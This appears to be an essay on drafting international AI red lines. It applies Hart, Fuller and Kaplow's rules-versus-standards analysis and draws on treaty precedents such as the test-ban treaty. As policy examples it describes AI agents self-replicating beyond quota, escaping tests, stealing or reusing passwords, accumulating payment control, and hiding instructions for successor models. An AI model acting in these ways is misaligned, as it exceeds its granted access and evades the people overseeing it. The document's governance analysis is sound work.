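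Hart thought that even rules written in a perfect language would leave gaps. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. Whoever banned cars from a park chose quiet over drivers' convenience but never weighed quiet against a child's enjoyment of a toy car, so whoever decides that case has to make a new choice. Similarly, someone drafting a red line who pictures a model spreading across strangers' servers may never have thought about an agent that starts one copy more than its quota allows.

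The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied that readers need a rule's purpose even when its words seem clear. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked whether the park rule would stop a town from mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright while waiting for a delayed train. Another arrives with a blanket and pillow, and the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the first man slept, even though the law is aimed at people like the second.

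A red line should therefore state its purpose as well as the forbidden act. But a government accused of crossing the line can then admit what it did and argue that the act did not undermine the purpose.

Hart also explained why some conduct suits a firm rule. The law can ban killing because few circumstances change how people judge it, and the main exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to describe. But careful driving depends on the road, the weather and whether a passenger needs urgent medical help, so the law asks for "reasonable" care and lets courts decide what that means. By this test, a firm rule would work for letting software launch nuclear weapons but not for "undue" influence, because what counts as undue depends on the circumstances.

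### How often people need an answer

Lawyers often distinguish rules, whose content is settled before people act, from standards, whose content an adjudicator supplies afterwards. A list of chemicals that factories may not release into a river is a rule, and a ban on releasing "hazardous substances" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to study the chemicals first, but standards cost more to apply, because each factory and each court has to work out what is hazardous. Rules therefore tend to be worthwhile when similar situations come up often.

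If a rule costs F more to write than a standard, and saves s each time somebody has to work out whether a plan is legal, it pays for itself after n decisions, where

n × s > F.

Suppose a precise definition of self-replication costs governments an extra $20 million to negotiate, and saves developers $90,000 in tests and legal advice for each system they plan. The total savings exceed the extra cost once developers have planned 223 systems. They could reach that number even if nobody is accused of a breach for years, because every company that builds an agent has to decide whether the agent may copy itself. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, pointed out that the number of court cases can be a poor guide to how many people a rule affects, since a clear rule can lead countless people to comply without any case arising.

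Mistakes can cost far more than legal fees. If vague wording leads one developer in 10,000 to release a system that does $10 billion of damage, a rule that prevented this would save another $1 million per decision on average. It would then pay for itself after 19 systems. This assumes that the drafters put the line in the right place, since a precise rule that permits the dangerous system would not prevent the damage.

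Published applications of Kaplow's argument to AI support different conclusions. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) favours rules because AI is spreading through everyday life. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) notes that only a handful of developers can be at the frontier at any time, which suggests that some detailed rules would rarely be used. Which observation matters more depends on the red line. Thousands of companies run agents that might copy themselves, but perhaps five will soon have to decide whether a model is too good at AI research, and each may face the question in a different form. Kaplow's argument therefore favours a standard for AI research, although waiting for the first case could be most dangerous there.

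### Before or after the first case

People who want definitions written first argue that punishing somebody under a rule nobody could have understood beforehand is unfair, and that a limit can't deter a company that can't tell where it is. The best reply is that precision also helps people who want to get around a rule. Kaplow accepts that vagueness can be useful against tax evasion for this reason. Nvidia could design the A800 to fall just below a published figure, which would have been harder if the limit had been "too powerful". Between rival states, though, fair notice is probably worth the extra evasion, because a government condemned under a vague line will say that its enemies invented the rule afterwards, and its allies will believe it.

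They also argue that the first case could sometimes be a catastrophe that leaves no later cases to decide. Kaplow adds that everybody goes without guidance while a court waits for a suitable case, sometimes for decades, and that courts often know little more at the end of the wait than at the start. Commissioning a study would be quicker. Supporters of precedent can answer that early cases are often mild, though nothing guarantees that they will be. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, exposed a doubtful exemption in European law without causing a catastrophe.

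The main argument for precedent is that early definitions can make early mistakes permanent. Hart warned that overly rigid rules settle questions about future cases "in the dark". In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it that November. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and people now run larger ones on their phones. Caution was reasonable at the time, but a treaty that permanently banned anything as capable as GPT-2 would have outlawed almost every useful language model since.

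Kaplow answers that governments can revise rules, as they do with tax codes. This is less convincing for treaties, because a state that benefits from a mistake in a treaty can often block the correction. Precedents can also make mistakes permanent. If the first ruling on deception concerns an unusual military system, later panels may apply its reasoning to ordinary chatbots.

### Treaties with undefined words

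The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", as the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) records, but doesn't define an explosion. This caused a long argument over hydronuclear experiments, which release very small amounts of nuclear energy. According to ACRONYM Reports, the United States wanted the nuclear powers to allow one another tests equivalent to up to 4 pounds (1.8 kilograms) of explosive. China feared it lacked the technology for such small tests and wanted to ban any weapon test that released nuclear energy.

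In August 1995 President Bill Clinton accepted a limit of zero, and France and Britain did the same within five weeks. The limit ruled out all nuclear explosions but still allowed some releases of nuclear energy. *Article I*, an American government analysis of the treaty, explains that the United States considered a definition unnecessary and probably harmful. It lists examples of permitted activities instead, including experiments in which lasers start nuclear reactions in pellets a few millimetres wide. The list is not part of the treaty. The negotiators also rejected a ban on preparing for a test, partly because they found preparation too hard to define. A ban on "working towards" superintelligence may face the same difficulty.

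The undefined word helped governments reach agreement, and 187 states have signed. But governments still accuse one another of carrying out very small tests. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had secretly carried out a "decoupled" test, one designed to weaken the seismic signal, in June 2020. China called the allegation "entirely unfounded" (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). President Donald Trump has also accused Russia of testing, which Russia denies (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

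A definition wouldn't resolve the dispute with China, because China denies that there was a test. Inspectors might resolve it, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it enters into force. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) attributes the delay to key states that have not ratified the treaty, including the United States and China. The negotiators spent years arguing over amounts far too small for the treaty's monitoring network, which was designed to detect explosions of about 1,000 tonnes. A limit of zero does have one practical advantage over a limit of 4 pounds, because an inspector can prove a breach by showing that any nuclear explosion took place, without measuring its size.

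Disagreement over a definition can also delay an agreement. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and they still have no binding treaty and no agreed definition of such a weapon.

Definitions were only one of the obstacles, but they show how states can use wording to protect their own weapons. Since 2012 American policy has defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower category, limited to weapons that nobody can stop once they start and that learn new functions by themselves. A ban using that definition would prohibit almost nothing that any army owns. Israel's Harpy drone, which China bought in the 1990s, searches for radar signals and dives at their source. It meets the American definition but not the Chinese one, because it doesn't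 learn.

### Agreeing on the meaning later

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have clarified it without amending it. They hold a review conference about every five years and record what they agree the text means. Article I bans developing and keeping biological weapons but doesn't mention using them, which an older treaty from 1925 already prohibited. In 1996 Iran proposed amending the convention to ban use explicitly. The conference instead recorded a shared understanding that using biological weapons is effectively a violation of Article I. Conferences have also confirmed that the ban covers artificially created organisms, so genetic engineering didn't make the text obsolete. This process is quick and easy, but a single state can prevent consensus. The 2022 conference ended without an agreed review of the treaty's articles.

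Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives such understandings legal weight by requiring anyone interpreting a treaty to consider later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and later practice that shows such an agreement. Practice can even override the apparent wording. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of all five permanent members for most Security Council decisions, but the council has long let a resolution pass when one of them abstains. The International Court of Justice accepted this in 1971. But a majority can't impose its reading in this way. In the whaling case, the court refused to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as a later agreement on what the whaling convention meant.

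For AI, the greater danger may be that governments stay silent about possible breaches. If they say nothing while several companies' agents escape from tests, a state accused years later could argue that everyone had accepted that the treaty didn't cover such escapes. The parties should object in writing to conduct they consider a breach, even when they don't want to punish anyone.

### Narrowing the grey zone around "power-seeking"

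*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes a method of working through cases until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. Drafters can try it on the paper's trial definition of power-seeking, which is an action that gives a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Persuasively answering a user's question is clearly acceptable, while stealing an administrator's password and using it to open a secret account is clearly unacceptable. The cases below fall between these two, and each ruling adds to the definition.

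| Case | Ruling | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| An agent rents a second server within its user's budget | Allowed | Gains don't count if an entitled person knowingly approved them |
| An agent openly asks for wider access and gives its real reasons | Allowed | Asking is not seeking power |
| An agent tries to steal a password and fails | Forbidden | An attempt counts, even if the agent gains nothing |
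| An agent finishes a job, then uses the customer's password for a different one | Forbidden | Permission ends with the task |
| An agent gains control of a firm's payments through 200 small requests, all approved | Forbidden, unless somebody approved the total | Approving the parts does not amount to approving the whole |

After these five rulings, the definition could read: an AI system seeks power if it obtains or tries to obtain access, money or computing capacity that no entitled person has knowingly approved for its current task. Approval of separate requests does not cover their combined effect.

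The new wording drops "substantially", and nobody has to predict what the system could achieve in future. An investigator would instead compare the system's logs with its permissions. But the wording is too broad, because it covers an agent that opens a file in the wrong folder. A sixth case could establish that access doesn't count unless the system could use it to spend money, control other computers or resist correction. The definition would also miss an AI adviser that persuades a minister to give its developer more contracts, since the adviser obtains nothing for itself and the minister knowingly approves. That case probably belongs under a separate rule on manipulation.

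Hart's argument is a reason to doubt that the ambiguity will ever become negligible, because new technology keeps producing new cases. Drafters can at least measure their progress, for example by giving the same 100 unfamiliar cases to three separate panels before and after the panels study the worked examples. If the panels disagree on 30 cases beforehand and on eight afterwards, the examples are helping, and drafters can use those eight to find where the text needs more work.

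### Precedents without a disaster

A treaty body could write hundreds of hypothetical cases before anything goes wrong. These take little effort to write, but their writers choose the facts and tend to leave out the confusing ones. Governments may also agree on how to judge an imaginary country and then change their minds when the accused is an ally.

Ruling on test results would let a panel work from real cases in which no one was harmed. For example, it could decide whether a break-in during the UK institute's Zero Energy tests counts towards a hacking threshold when a setup error gave the model extra access. These rulings should carry no penalty, because penalties would give developers a reason to stop sharing results. The Future Society similarly suggests using evidence from incidents to refine red lines.

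Advisory opinions let a court answer a legal question when nobody has been accused of a breach, but the court may not have an answer. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether threatening or using nuclear weapons was ever lawful. Two years later the judges split seven to seven on the central question, which the president decided with a casting vote. The court still said it could not determine whether using them would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A narrower question from a developer about a planned system would be easier to answer, though the developer would have to reveal its plans.

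Official guidelines are the quickest of these methods and can cover many cases at once, as the European Commission's do for banned practices. But unless the treaty makes them binding, a company can follow them carefully and still be found in breach if the adjudicator reads the treaty differently.

According to The Future Society, some participants in the Athens Roundtable wanted to apply existing treaties to AI through litigation and court rulings. They feared that negotiating new treaties would produce weaker ones. In cases where an AI helped someone with biological or chemical weapons, courts could then rely on treaty terms whose meaning has been settled for decades. This approach would do little about AI self-replication or deception, which no existing arms treaty covers.

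### A fixed core, an annex and an interpreter

A treaty could combine the two approaches. Its core would contain a few short prohibitions and their purposes, which states could change only by formal amendment. An annex would contain the thresholds, test budgets and worked cases, which the parties could change by vote. A standing panel would interpret both and answer questions from states and developers within a fixed time.

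Hart described a similar arrangement in domestic law. A legislature requires factories to be safe, and an agency then specifies what counts as safe in each industry before anyone faces a penalty. The AI panel could likewise allow penalties only for conduct that the core or a published case plainly covered at the time. In the grey zone, the panel could order a developer to stop but could not punish past conduct. If a model were found hiding instructions for its successor in training data, and no published case covered this, the panel could halt the work that week and publish its reasons. The parties could then add the case to the annex.

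Whoever controls the panel could loosen a red line without amending the treaty. The leading developers are the most likely to try. Few people outside these companies understand the newest systems, so many of the panel's experts will have worked for a developer or hope to. Developers could also work through friendly governments. At the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, a private company that runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry has represented the country at meetings. The United States and China could protect their companies by insisting that every ruling needs consensus, which would give each of them a veto. Governments with no leading developer might instead use strict rulings to slow down the countries ahead of them.

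Members could be barred from cases involving a recent employer, and the panel could publish its votes and dissents. The parties could be allowed to overturn a ruling by a two-thirds vote, but not to block it beforehand. Each safeguard has drawbacks. A strict rule on former employers, for example, would exclude some of the few people able to understand a case about a new model, and the remaining members might have to rely on the developer's explanation of what its system did.
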